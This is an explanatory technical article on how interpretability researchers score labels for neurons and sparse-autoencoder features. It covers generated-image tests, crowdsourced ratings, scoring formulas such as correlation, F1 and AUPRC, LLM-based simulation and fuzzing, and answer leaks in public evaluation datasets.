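*LINE* uses generated images to find labels as well as to test them. A language model proposes a label, an image generator makes five images of it, and the neuron's average activation on those images becomes the label's score. The language model then uses the scores so far to propose another label. After ten rounds and a final attempt at a more general description, *LINE* picks the label with the highest score. For about a quarter of the neurons, this was a label the language model had added to the starting vocabulary of ImageNet classes.

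*LINE*'s labels had an average AUROC of 0.95 on CoSy's test, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.82 for INVERT. But *LINE* and CoSy used the same generator, so the search could have favoured labels that suited that generator's style. With a different generator, *LINE*'s CoSy scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods.

They also ran a test without generated images. They used SigLIP, a model of the same kind as CLIP, to estimate how well each label fitted each real photograph, then correlated these estimates with the neuron's activations. *LINE* still came first overall, and changing its generator made no real difference, but its average correlation was only about 0.05, compared with 0.04 for the next best method.

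The same label can have an AUROC of 0.95 and a correlation of 0.05. Suppose a neuron responds equally to violins, dogs and twenty other things. Generated images of violins will activate it more than most control photographs do, so "violin" gets a high AUROC. But few photographs in the dataset contain violins, and most of the neuron's activity comes from other things, so the label correlates only weakly with its activation across the dataset.

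### What a prompt leaves unlabelled

The main limitation of using prompts as concept labels is that they label only the generated images. In this example, nobody has labelled the control photographs, so some of them may contain violins. Researchers therefore can't work out what share of the images that activate the neuron contain violins. They can use generated images to estimate a label's precision, but not its recall.

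Even for the generated images, the prompt doesn't list everything they show. Images generated from "spider" will often include a web, so a neuron that responds to webs can respond to them too, and we can't use them to find out that the label "spider" is wrong. Generators also sometimes leave out things that are in the prompt, so someone has to look at the images.

Image editing can help determine whether a neuron responds to the spider or its web. *LINE* used a generator to remove the labelled object from a photograph while keeping the rest of the scene. Removing a volcano reduced one neuron's activation to nearly zero, which is much better evidence for "volcano" than a set of pictures that all contain mountains, smoke and sky. The editing sometimes failed to remove the object or left visible flaws, so it doesn't always give a clear answer.

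### Paid raters

To measure recall, someone has to check which ordinary images contain the concept. People can do this for almost any label, but datasets are large and people make mistakes. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan, Kulkarni and Weng, 2026) presents an affordable way to do it.

They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each task showed a label and 15 images, and the worker selected the images that contained the concept. A task cost six cents, including fees, or $0.004 per image. Having three people judge all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set would cost about $600 per label, or around $1 million for several thousand neurons.

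The workers' answers disagreed with the ImageNet labels about 23% of the time. For a rare concept, an error rate like that is disastrous. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 images contain the concept and that one rater judges them all:

- Of the 10 images with the concept, the rater marks about 7.7 as "yes".
- Of the 990 without it, the rater wrongly marks about 228 as "yes".

About 97% of the "yes" marks are false. A majority vote among three raters only reduces this to about 94%, because at least two of the three will still be wrong on about 13% of the images.

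This calculation assumes that raters are equally likely to be wrong about any image and that they make mistakes independently. They probably make fewer mistakes on images unrelated to the concept. Some of the 23% may also be errors in the ImageNet labels. The rate also depends on the concepts. An earlier version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), used five neurons with unambiguous concepts such as "lizard" and measured 13%.

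### Pooling the votes

*Beyond Top Activations* replaces the majority vote with Bayes' rule, which takes into account how rare the concept is. If π is the probability that an image contains the concept before anyone votes, η is the error rate, and *k* of *m* raters say "yes", then

P(present | votes) = π(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ / [π(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ + (1 − π)ηᵏ(1 − η)ᵐ⁻ᵏ].

With π = 5%, η = 23% and three "yes" votes out of three, the numerator is 0.05 × 0.77³ ≈ 0.0228. The other term in the denominator is 0.95 × 0.23³ ≈ 0.0116. The probability is 0.0228 / 0.0344, or about 66%.

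| "Yes" votes out of three | Majority vote | Probability that the concept is present |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Present | 66% |
| 2 | Present | 15% |
| 1 | Absent | 1.5% |
| 0 | Absent | 0.1% |

Majority voting would label an image with two "yes" votes as containing the concept, although the concept is probably absent. The method instead uses the probability that the concept is present as the label, so this image counts as 0.15 rather than 1.

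The starting value of 5% is the same for every image. SigLIP can supply better starting values by scoring images higher the more they look like a match. The raters' votes then correct these estimates.

### Choosing which images to show

The other saving comes from showing raters fewer images. *Beyond Top Activations* scores a label by the correlation between activations and concept labels, which reflects the whole range of activations, not only the top. A random sample gives a poor estimate of this correlation when the concept is rare. Each ImageNet class makes up 0.1% of the validation images, so a random sample of 180 would contain none of a given class about 84% of the time.

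The solution is importance sampling, which draws informative images more often and then corrects for the uneven sampling. The correlation is the average over all images of the product *ā*(x) · *c̄*(x), where *ā* is the activation and *c̄* the concept label, each shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimate is most precise when the chance of drawing an image is proportional to the absolute value of this product. This favours images that strongly activate the neuron and contain the concept.

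Nobody knows the concept labels before the study, so SigLIP's guesses stand in for them. The chance of drawing image x is

q(x) = 0.8 · q_SigLIP(x) + 0.2 · p(x),

where p(x) is the chance under plain random sampling. The second term ensures that every image has some chance of appearing, even if SigLIP is wrong about it. Each sampled image then gets the weight p(x)/q(x). An image that was ten times as likely to appear as under random sampling counts for a tenth as much, so the extra matching images don't inflate the score.

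This reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13, and pooling the votes reduced the ratings needed per image by a factor of about 3. Even when SigLIP could barely recognise a concept, the guided sample was no less accurate than a random one. Together, the two techniques cut the cost of a study of 1,000 pairs of neurons and labels from about $90,000 to $2,160, or $2.16 per pair, which pays for three ratings of each of 180 images.

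### What the raters found

The 1,000 pairs came from 100 neurons in each of two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and ViT-B-16, with labels from five methods. Linear Explanations, which Oikarinen and Weng had fitted to the whole range of activations, did best. It was restricted here to one concept per neuron, and its average correlation was still only around 0.2. Two methods based on large language models, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, did no better than simpler ones. The study attributes this partly to labels that fit the top images too narrowly.

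Although scores were low overall, several neurons in ViT-B-16 had labels with correlations above 0.5, including one neuron that seems to respond only to ibexes and mountain goats. But a neuron in ResNet-50 responded to both trains and invertebrates, and no single concept could describe it well.

The size of Linear Explanations' lead, and of the scores themselves, depends heavily on how the researchers turned votes into concept labels. Linear Explanations used SigLIP to choose its labels, and the study used SigLIP again to set the starting probabilities for the votes. With those probabilities, Linear Explanations averaged 0.25 on ViT-B-16, against 0.16 for CLIP-Dissect. When every image started at 5% instead, it still came first, but the averages were 0.10 and 0.09, a difference that could easily be chance.

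Better raters would probably help. In a test with ten neurons, three of the researchers agreed with each other far more often than the workers did (0.77 against 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement in the main study was even lower, at 0.27 and 0.19 for the two networks, partly because some labels were unclear. For example, one of MAIA's labels was "Undetermined Selectivity", which raters can't identify in an image.

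### Doing without raters

SigLIP, which already guides the sampling and the votes, could also supply all the concept labels. *Beyond Top Activations* found that this gave only about 15% more error than the human study. Labelling the whole dataset this way takes about 20 minutes on one graphics card. In the study's tests, SigLIP alone worked best when fewer than about 100 human ratings per label were available. Between 100 and 1,000, combining it with human votes worked best, and above 1,000, human votes worked better without it.

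Those tests used ImageNet classes and broader categories built from them, which such models mostly recognise well. Even so, for about one neuron in ten, SigLIP could barely distinguish images with the concept from images without it. It would presumably do worse on medical scans or on labels such as "weighted axis", which *LINE* produced for one neuron.

The correlation also depends on the details of the setup. *Beyond Top Activations* and *LINE* both used SigLIP to score CLIP-Dissect's labels for the same layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The first reports an average correlation of 0.19 and the second 0.03. The two studies may have differed in the version of the network, the candidate words, or the way they turned SigLIP's output into concept labels. Correlations from different papers can be compared only if the papers used the same procedure.

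## Choosing the score

A formula turns the unit's activations and the concept labels into a score, and the choice of formula can change that score greatly. The dog unit's label scores 0.10 on one common formula and 0.95 on another.

Oikarinen and colleagues compare 18 scores in a framework called NeuronEval, which also covers the evaluations in 19 earlier studies. It treats an evaluation as a comparison of two lists with one entry per input:

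- *a*ₖ holds the activations of unit *k*.
- *c*ₜ holds the presence of the concept named by label *t*, from 0 (absent) to 1 (present).

The inputs can be whole images, single pixels or tokens, and the concept labels can come from any source. The formula is the same in every case, so researchers can study it separately from these choices.

### Why rating top examples measures only recall

Suppose that raters look at a unit's top-activating images and judge whether each one fits the label. In NeuronEval's notation, B turns a list into zeros and ones. B(*a*ₖ) has a 1 for each image among the top activations, and B(*c*ₜ) has a 1 for each image in which at least half of the raters saw the concept. The score is

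B(*a*ₖ) · B(*c*ₜ) / ‖B(*a*ₖ)‖₁.

The numerator counts the images with a 1 in both lists, and the denominator counts the images with a 1 in B(*a*ₖ). The result is recall, the share of active images that contain the concept.

An image outside the top has a 0 in B(*a*ₖ), so it adds nothing to either number, whatever it shows. This saves work in the study, because nobody has to label those images.

### The formulas

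Most of the scores use four counts, which treat the label as a prediction of whether the unit is active:

- **TP** (true positives): the concept is present and the unit is active. The dog unit has 500.
- **FP** (false positives): the concept is present but the unit is inactive. It has 4,500.
- **FN** (false negatives): the unit is active without the concept. It has none.
- **TN** (true negatives): the concept is absent and the unit is inactive. It has 45,000.

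If *n* is the number of inputs, then

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

accuracy = (TP + TN) / *n*

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that contain the concept and activate the unit, divided by the number that do either or both. F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so both scores always rank labels in the same order.

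Pearson correlation can use the activations themselves, without a cutoff:

correlation = (1/*n*) Σ (*a*ᵢ − μₐ)(*c*ᵢ − μ_c) / (σₐσ_c),

where μ is the mean of a list and σ its standard deviation. The correlation is high if the unit's activation tends to be above average when the concept is present and below average when it is absent.

AUC, which many papers call AUROC, is the probability that a random active input has a higher concept value than a random inactive one, with ties counting as half. Every active image in the example contains a dog, and so do 9.1% of the inactive ones. The AUC is therefore 0.909 + 0.091/2, or about 0.95.

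AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. To calculate it, a researcher lowers a cutoff on the concept values step by step, finds the precision P and recall R at each step, and adds up

AUPRC = Σ (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) Pᵢ.

The dog labels are only zeros and ones, so recall jumps from 0 to 1 in one step at a precision of 0.10, which gives an AUPRC of 0.10.

The mean activation difference, or MAD, is

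MAD = mean activation with the concept − mean activation without it.

CoSy's version also divides this by a standard deviation, so that units with large activations don't get large scores automatically.

AUC and AUPRC also have inverse versions, in which the unit's activation predicts the concept. Kopf and colleagues' CoSy test uses the inverse AUC. If we count the dog unit's activations only as on or off, its inverse AUC is 0.55, compared with 0.95 in the other direction. Papers often call both versions "AUC", so a reader has to check whether the activation or the concept is the predictor.

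### A unit that responds to pets

Oikarinen and colleagues show the basic problem with six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the first three, so the right label is "pet". The table adds F1 scores to their results.

| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
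| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The overly generic label "animal" gets perfect recall, and the overly specific labels "dog" and "cat" get perfect precision. Only "pet" gets a perfect IoU or F1. The correlation for "animal" is undefined because the label covers every image and so doesn't vary.

### Why rare concepts inflate some scores

The next table gives the dog unit's scores, with activations counted as on or off. The last column gives the scores if dogs are ten times rarer, with 500 of the 50,000 images containing a dog and 50 of those activating the unit. The label is as good as before, in that every image that activates the unit contains a dog and one dog image in ten activates it.

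| Score | Dogs in 10% of images | Dogs in 1% of images |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 |
| Precision | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| IoU | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| F1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| AUPRC | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| MAD | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Correlation | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Accuracy | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| AUC | 0.95 | 0.995 |

Accuracy is high because 45,000 of the 50,000 images contain no dog and don't activate the unit, and the label is correct on all of them. The label "unicorn" would have an even higher accuracy on the original images, 0.99, because it would be wrong only about the 500 active ones.

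AUC does not have that flaw, since "unicorn" would get 0.5. But AUC understates the problem of the 4,500 false positives, because it compares them with all 49,500 inactive images. They matter a lot to anyone who uses the label, since they make up nine in ten of the dog pictures.

Researchers often explain this by saying that AUC is unsuitable for imbalanced data and that AUPRC is better. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that AUPRC is not better in general. Both scores depend on the false-positive rate, but AUPRC divides it by the share of inputs that the predictor selects. In the dog example, the false-positive rate is 9.1%, the label "dog" selects 10% of the images and the unit is inactive on 99% of them, so

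AUPRC = 1 − 0.99 × 0.091 / 0.10 ≈ 0.10.

Correcting a mistake among the inputs the predictor ranks highest raises AUPRC more than correcting one lower down. Either correction raises AUC by the same amount. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two scores should depend on which mistakes matter, not on how rare the positives are.

This still supports AUPRC for neuron labels, but for a different reason. Someone who reads the label "dog" will expect the unit to activate on dog pictures, so mistakes matter most on those pictures, which the label ranks highest.

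### Removing and adding concept labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the pet example into two general tests. They start with a unit whose correct label they know, or have a good candidate for, and deliberately damage its concept labels:

1. In the *Missing Labels test*, they change each 1 in the concept list to 0 with a probability of one half. The list then resembles that of a label that is too specific, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats.
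2. In the *Extra Labels test*, they change random 0s to 1s until the list has about twice as many 1s. This resembles a label that is too generic, such as "animal" for a dog unit.
3. They recalculate the score and check whether it fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. They repeat this for every unit and report the percentage of units whose score fell.

A score passes if this percentage is above 90 in both tests, for both real and simulated units. The eight sets of real units came from image models and two versions of GPT-2. Six sets contained units whose concept was known, such as classifier outputs, and two contained units from hidden layers. The simulated units matched their concept perfectly, and the concept's frequency ranged from half of the inputs to one in 10,000.

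These are the main results for the real units:

| Score | Missing Labels | Extra Labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Pass |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | Pass |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Pass |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Pass |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | Fail |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fail |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fail |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 99.99% | Fail |
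| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fail |

Only the top five of the 18 scores pass. Recall gets 0% on the Extra Labels test because adding concept labels can never lower it. Removing labels changes precision only by chance, because a random half of the dog pictures activates the unit about as often as all of them do. Even correlation fails if researchers calculate it on a sample that over-represents the top activations.

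The simulated units show the effect of rare concepts more clearly. If a share γ of the inputs contains the concept, doubling the number of positive labels lowers accuracy by γ, F1 by 1/3 and IoU by 1/2. For a concept in one of every 10,000 inputs, accuracy falls by only 0.0001, even though half of the positive labels are now wrong. When the concept appeared in more than about 10% of inputs, every score except recall passed the Extra Labels test.

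The failures matter for published results, because recall, AUC and MAD are all in common use. CoSy's two scores, inverse AUC and MAD, both fail the Missing Labels test. Failing it is an advantage when the images are generated, because the concept labels are then incomplete anyway, but it also means neither score is enough alone. Bouanani and colleagues therefore also report the correlation on real images, with concept labels from SigLIP. Another solution is to measure precision on generated inputs and recall on real ones, as Huang and colleagues did, and combine them into F1.

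### How far to trust the two tests

Some scores do poorly in particular settings despite better averages. On their project page, Oikarinen and colleagues count a score as passing if it falls at least 90% of the time in each setting, and only correlation and cosine similarity pass. For the output units of a network trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, F1 and IoU fell in 56.8% of cases when labels were missing, and AUPRC fell in 84.4%.

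A strict activation cutoff may be part of the reason. Far fewer images pass the dog unit's cutoff than contain dogs, and removing half of the dog labels would lower the unit's F1 only from 0.18 to 0.17. With a stricter cutoff or fewer images, random variation could easily hide a drop that small.

The two hidden layers had no known correct labels, so Oikarinen and colleagues treated the label with the highest IoU as correct. This gives IoU and F1 an advantage on those layers, since any damage to the list that maximises IoU is likely to lower IoU. All five scores also passed in the simulations, which don't have this problem.

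Errors in real labels also aren't random. To check whether this matters, Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the random changes with real categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings, swapping a class of image for the smallest category containing it. The verdicts stayed the same, and they call the results essentially identical, but some of the numbers changed a lot. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on active and inactive inputs, rose from 0% to 64.5% on the Extra Labels test. One likely reason is that many real categories more than double the number of labelled images.

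### Units whose function is known

A good score must pass both tests, but passing them isn't enough. The tests only compare a correct label with half or double versions of itself, so they don't show whether a score can distinguish "dog" from "violin".

To test each score, Oikarinen and colleagues used units with known concepts, mostly classifier outputs. They scored every unit with every label in the set, over a million pairs in total, and checked whether correct pairs scored higher than incorrect ones. They summarised the results with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 if a score ranks every correct pair above every incorrect one and about 0 for random guessing.

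| Score | Average result over ten setups |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.81 |
| Precision | 0.80 |
| AUC | 0.77 |
| Accuracy | 0.72 |
| MAD | 0.70 |
| Recall | 0.67 |

Correlation did best, and the scores that had passed the two tests ranked highest. But the gap between passing and failing scores was small. Precision, which failed, came within about 0.01 of F1, which passed. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that correlation and cosine similarity do better than F1 because turning activations into zeros and ones discards information.

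The source of the concept labels also affects the ranking. In the three setups on ImageNet and Places365 that used labels from SigLIP, AUPRC came first and correlation second. Most researchers can't afford human labels for a whole dataset, so AUPRC deserves more attention than it would get based on its overall average alone.

These results may not carry over to hidden units. Training pushes an output unit to respond only to one class, whereas a hidden unit may respond to several things at varying strengths. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) makes a similar point about labelling methods. Researchers often test these methods by comparing their labels for output units with the class names, but good results on that test don't establish that a method's labels for the layer before the output are accurate. Oikarinen and colleagues also warn against relying too strongly on their ranking, though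 they are more confident about the two tests because the simulations apply to any kind of unit.

Correlation has some independent support. *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025) matched features to attributes of the items being recommended, and found that correlation was a better indicator than AUC of how well a feature corresponded to an attribute. AUC could be high even for features that also responded to many items without the attribute. This was an informal observation, not a controlled comparison.

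Researchers still use different scores. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches each human-annotated concept to the feature with the highest F1. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein language models, labels each neuron with the concept that has the highest inverse AUC. Inverse AUC is riskier than F1 because a rare concept that covers only part of what a neuron responds to can score almost as high as the right one.

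### Weaknesses of the scores that pass

Cosine similarity is calculated like correlation, but without subtracting each list's mean. Adding the same number to all of a unit's activations therefore changes the score, even though the next layer can subtract that number and leave the network's output unchanged. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of a set of units, cosine similarity's result on the test with known concepts fell from 0.90 to 0.04, according to their table (the text gives 0.99 and 0.01). The other scores didn't change. Correlation is the better choice for this reason.

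IoU and F1 depend on the activation cutoff, just as precision does. With the cutoff at the top 1%, the label "dog" gets an IoU of 0.10 both for a perfect dog detector and for a unit that responds only to 500 spaniels among the dogs.

So an IoU of 0.10 can be the highest possible result or a poor one. Oikarinen and colleagues chose the cutoff that worked best on a random 5% of the units and tested it on the rest. This is better than choosing a cutoff for each unit after seeing the results, but they found that no single cutoff suited all units.

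Correlation avoids the cutoff, but it doesn't show how a label is wrong. When the concept and the activations are both rare and we count each as on or off, the correlation is roughly the square root of precision times recall. A correlation of about 0.3 could therefore mean a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1, as for the dog unit, or 0.3 for both. In the first case the researcher should look for a narrower label, while in the second the label is probably both too broad and too narrow. Precision and recall are therefore worth reporting alongside the correlation.

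Whatever the score, the concept labels used to calculate it should not come from the model that helped choose the unit's label. *DUNE* (2026) uses one version of SigLIP 2, the successor to SigLIP, to choose a concept for each unit, and a larger version to calculate the correlation on held-out images. This is sensible, although two models from the same family may well share some mistakes.

### How many inputs a score needs

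A good formula still gives a poor estimate if there are too few relevant inputs. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how far a score measured on a random sample can be from its true value. For precision, recall and IoU, the error is at most

√(ln(2/δ) / 2*m*)

with probability 1 − δ, where *m* is the number of inputs that count towards the denominator.

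For precision, *m* is the number of inputs that contain the concept. If the concept appears in 0.1% of images, a random sample of 10,000 includes about ten that contain it. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the formula gives an error of up to 0.43, which makes the estimate almost useless. Reducing that to 0.05 takes about 740 images with the concept, or 740,000 random images. The formula covers the worst case, so the actual error is usually smaller. The importance sampling described earlier also reduces the number of images needed.

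In simulations with a concept this rare, Yan and colleagues found that precision and inverse AUC were much less reliable than recall and IoU. (Their paper swaps the names "precision" and "recall".) Accuracy took the fewest inputs to estimate, but that is no reason to use it, because even its exact value would be little evidence for or against the label.

A researcher who also uses the score to pick the best label from a list needs more inputs, because some labels will score too high by luck. The researcher has to divide δ by 1,000 for the formula to hold for 1,000 candidates at once, which raises the required number of images with the concept from about 740 to 2,100.

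### What counts as a good score

In the results for output units, the 0.88 for correlation measures how well correlation separates correct labels from incorrect ones. It is not the typical correlation of a correct label, so it does not provide a fixed pass mark, such as a correlation of 0.5.

Scores for hidden units are much lower. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues compared eight ways of producing one-concept labels for two image classifiers. With SigLIP's concept labels, the average correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.30. Labels that combined several concepts reached 0.35. A label that scores 0.4 is therefore well above average, but it leaves most of the variation in the hidden unit's activation unexplained.

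Single sparse-autoencoder features can also have modest F1 scores, even for easy concepts. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.446 for one feature and "tench", a kind of fish that was among the easiest concepts to separate in the paper's image collection. Five features together reached 0.768. The low score for one feature may therefore mean that the network spreads the concept over several features, not that "tench" describes them badly.

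The lowest F1 score worth taking seriously depends on how often the unit is active. The label "anything", which fits every input, gets an F1 of 0.67 for a unit that is active on half of all inputs, but only 0.02 for a unit that is active on 1%. A label with an F1 of 0.5 would therefore do worse than "anything" on the first unit and much better on the second.

The highest score a description can get depends on the quality of the concept labels. Suppose a unit responds perfectly to a concept found in 1% of images, but a random 5% of the labels are wrong. Most of the images labeled as containing the concept then don't contain it. The correlation between the unit's responses and the labels is only about 0.38, so a pass mark of 0.5 would reject a perfect description of the unit.

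A fixed pass mark can also ignore how often a neuron is active on images that don't match its label, as the 80% mark for image-search results does. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* used this mark to confirm labels for 32 of 64 neurons. The label "snowy_mountain" passed easily, with the neuron active on 95% of matching images, but the neuron was also active on 52.6% of other images. Another neuron's label, "snow, mountain", only just passed, at 80%, with the neuron active on 39.6% of other images. The gap between matching and other images was about 40 percentage points for both neurons, so the first label does not seem much safer than the second.

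A pass mark makes more sense when it is based on a particular use. Suppose someone wants to use a unit to find watermarked images, can tolerate missing one in ten, and has time to check two images for every real watermark. The label "watermark" needs a precision of at least 0.9 and a recall of at least 0.5, measured on the collection they plan to search. A label that meets both conditions is good enough for that job even if its F1 is only 0.64, and a label with a higher F1 could still fail one of them.

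## Scoring labels with a language model

For text, a language model can decide whether a label fits a passage, so nobody has to collect annotations or pay raters. Most researchers who do this use one of three tests: simulation, detection or fuzzing. In each test, a language model called the scorer is given the label and some text, and has to predict something about the unit's activations without seeing them.

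### Simulation

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced simulation in 2023. It has three steps:

1. The scorer receives the label and a passage.
2. For each token, it predicts the unit's activation on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. The researchers pool the tokens from all passages and calculate the correlation between predicted and true activations, which is the *simulation score*.

Suppose the label is "days of the week" and the passage is "The shop opens on Monday at nine".

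| | The | shop | opens | on | Monday | at | nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| True | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation for this passage is 0.97, even though the scorer missed the weak activation on "on".

Atkinson and Feucht mention that when language models both write and score labels, a label could help the scorer in a way that people can't follow. Bills and colleagues therefore checked that people also preferred the labels with higher scores.

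### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, argue that scoring labels for sparse-autoencoder features doesn't require such detailed predictions. These features are inactive on nearly all text, so a label is useful if it separates text that activates the feature from text that doesn't.

In *detection*, the scorer predicts whether a passage activates the feature. For the label "days of the week", it should answer yes to "The shop opens on Monday at nine" and no to "She bought bread and cheese". It doesn't have to identify which token is responsible.

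In *fuzzing*, the scorer receives a passage with some tokens marked and outputs yes or no depending on whether those tokens fit the label. The answer should be yes if "Monday" is marked in the first passage, and no if "bread" is marked in the second.

The two tests can give the same label very different scores. Suppose a feature responds to "on" before a day of the week, but its label is just "the word 'on'". The label will score high on fuzzing, because the marked word is "on" in the activating passages and usually another word in the rest. It will score lower on detection, because many of the passages that don't activate the feature also contain "on".

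To compare the tests, Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 labels fitted a total of 700 passages. The table also shows their estimates of each test's cost for 100,000 features, with 100 passages per feature and Llama 70B as the scorer. The last row shows a simpler test that measures how similar the vectors for the label and the passage are.

| Test | Estimated cost | Rank correlation with human ratings |
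|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Vector similarity | about $50 | 0.32 |

Fuzzing agreed best with human judgments and cost less than a fifth as much as simulation. Paulo and colleagues still recommend using more than one test, because each has its own weaknesses.

### Every unit instead of a chosen few

Researchers can use these tests to score the labels for a whole layer. OpenAI scored the labels of every neuron in GPT-2 and found that most of the labels were poor.

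The cost has also fallen. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) labelled and scored 540 features for about $50, including $45 for scoring.

Scoring on this scale also shows which ways of writing labels work. Paulo and colleagues scored more than 500 features on passages from every tenth of the activation range. Labels written only from the top examples were good at ruling out inactive passages. But they missed more weakly activating passages than labels written from the whole range did, which a test using only top examples would not have revealed.

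Paulo and colleagues tested labels on equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, but a typical feature is active on fewer than one passage in 10,000. As with the crosswalk neuron, a label can therefore score well even if most passages it matches in ordinary text don't activate the feature.

### Top-and-random sampling

Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually run it on only a few passages per unit. Random passages alone would work badly, because most units would be inactive on all of them, leaving no activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore used *top-and-random sampling*, taking five passages with top activations and five random ones for each neuron.

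This makes labels that are too broad look much better than they are. Suppose researchers test the label "dog" for the earlier dog unit on 25 images from the top 0.2% of its activations and 25 random images. All of the top images contain dogs. Only two or three of the random images will contain a dog, and the unit will probably be inactive on those. The label is wrong about only those two or three images out of 50, so the correlation is about 0.91 on this sample, compared with 0.30 on the whole dataset.

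Oikarinen and colleagues measured the effect with their Extra Labels test. Correlation fell for 99.9% of units with ordinary sampling, but for only 60.3% when the sample was 25 top inputs and 25 random ones. Sampling this way makes correlation behave more like recall.

Huang and colleagues give an example in which even a perfect simulation score is misleading. A neuron activates only on "2000", but its label is "year 2000 and 2001". If the two years are equally common in the test data, the label's precision is 0.5. The five top passages all contain "2000", so they fit the label. The mistake affects the score only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". If a share *q* of passages contains it, the probability of that is

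1 − (1 − *q*)⁵ ≈ 5*q*.

If *q* is one in 10,000, this is 0.05%, so the label would nearly always get a perfect score. This helps explain the low precision that Huang and colleagues found among labels with high simulation scores.

Giving the top passages less weight would correct their over-representation, but it wouldn't put "2001" into the sample. Detection has the same problem if its non-activating passages are random, since even a sample of 100 would have only about a 1% chance of including "2001". To find the mistake, researchers have to look for passages that contain "2001" or write some.

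### A high score without the label

A scorer can also do well without using the label if the way researchers prepared the passages gives away the answers. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) found such clues in several public evaluation datasets.

The main example comes from Neuronpedia, which stores the results of past fuzzing tests. Chen took 500 random features from one layer of GPT-2 small and examined 1,001 stored runs, nearly all of them by Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. Each run has 20 activating passages and five non-activating ones. The activating passages are 17 tokens long, and Neuronpedia cut them so that the strongest activation falls in the middle. It is exactly on the ninth token in 91.3% of them.

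The marks in an activating passage therefore nearly always include the ninth token. In the non-activating passages, a random-number generator chose which tokens to mark. The program reset the generator to the same starting value for each passage, so within a run the marks fell on the same positions every time, and almost never on the ninth.

Chen tested a rule that answers yes whenever the ninth token has a mark. The rule ignores both the label and the words in the passage. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on activating and non-activating passages, was 0.979. The language models, which had the label, averaged 0.838.

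The stored runs don't include the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the program's code. For activating passages, the code marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum, so the stored activations are enough to recover the marks. For non-activating passages, the positions of the marks depend on the generator's starting value, and Chen had to infer which version of the code Neuronpedia had used.

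If the marks in non-activating passages were instead in random positions, the ninth token would be marked about a fifth of the time, and the rule's accuracy would fall to 0.880. That is still higher than the language model's average of 0.838, but the rule would beat the language model in only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which could be chance (p = 0.16).

A second rule, which uses only the number of marks and not their positions, reached 0.969. The non-activating passages had 3.6 marks on average and the activating ones 1.9, because the program counted weakly active tokens when it decided how many marks to add but left them unmarked in the activating passages. The stored data therefore very likely reveal the answers, even if Chen inferred the wrong starting value.

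Chen found similar clues elsewhere. Delphi is EleutherAI's program for labelling and scoring features.

| Evaluation data | What the rule uses | Rule's score | Language model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 features, fuzzing | Whether the ninth token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| GPT-2 features, fuzzing | Number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Gemma-2-2B features, fuzzing | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
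| Current version of Delphi, fuzzing | Whether one fixed token has a mark | 0.978 | No stored runs |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 neurons, simulation | Whether the passage is among the first five | 0.227 | 0.160 |

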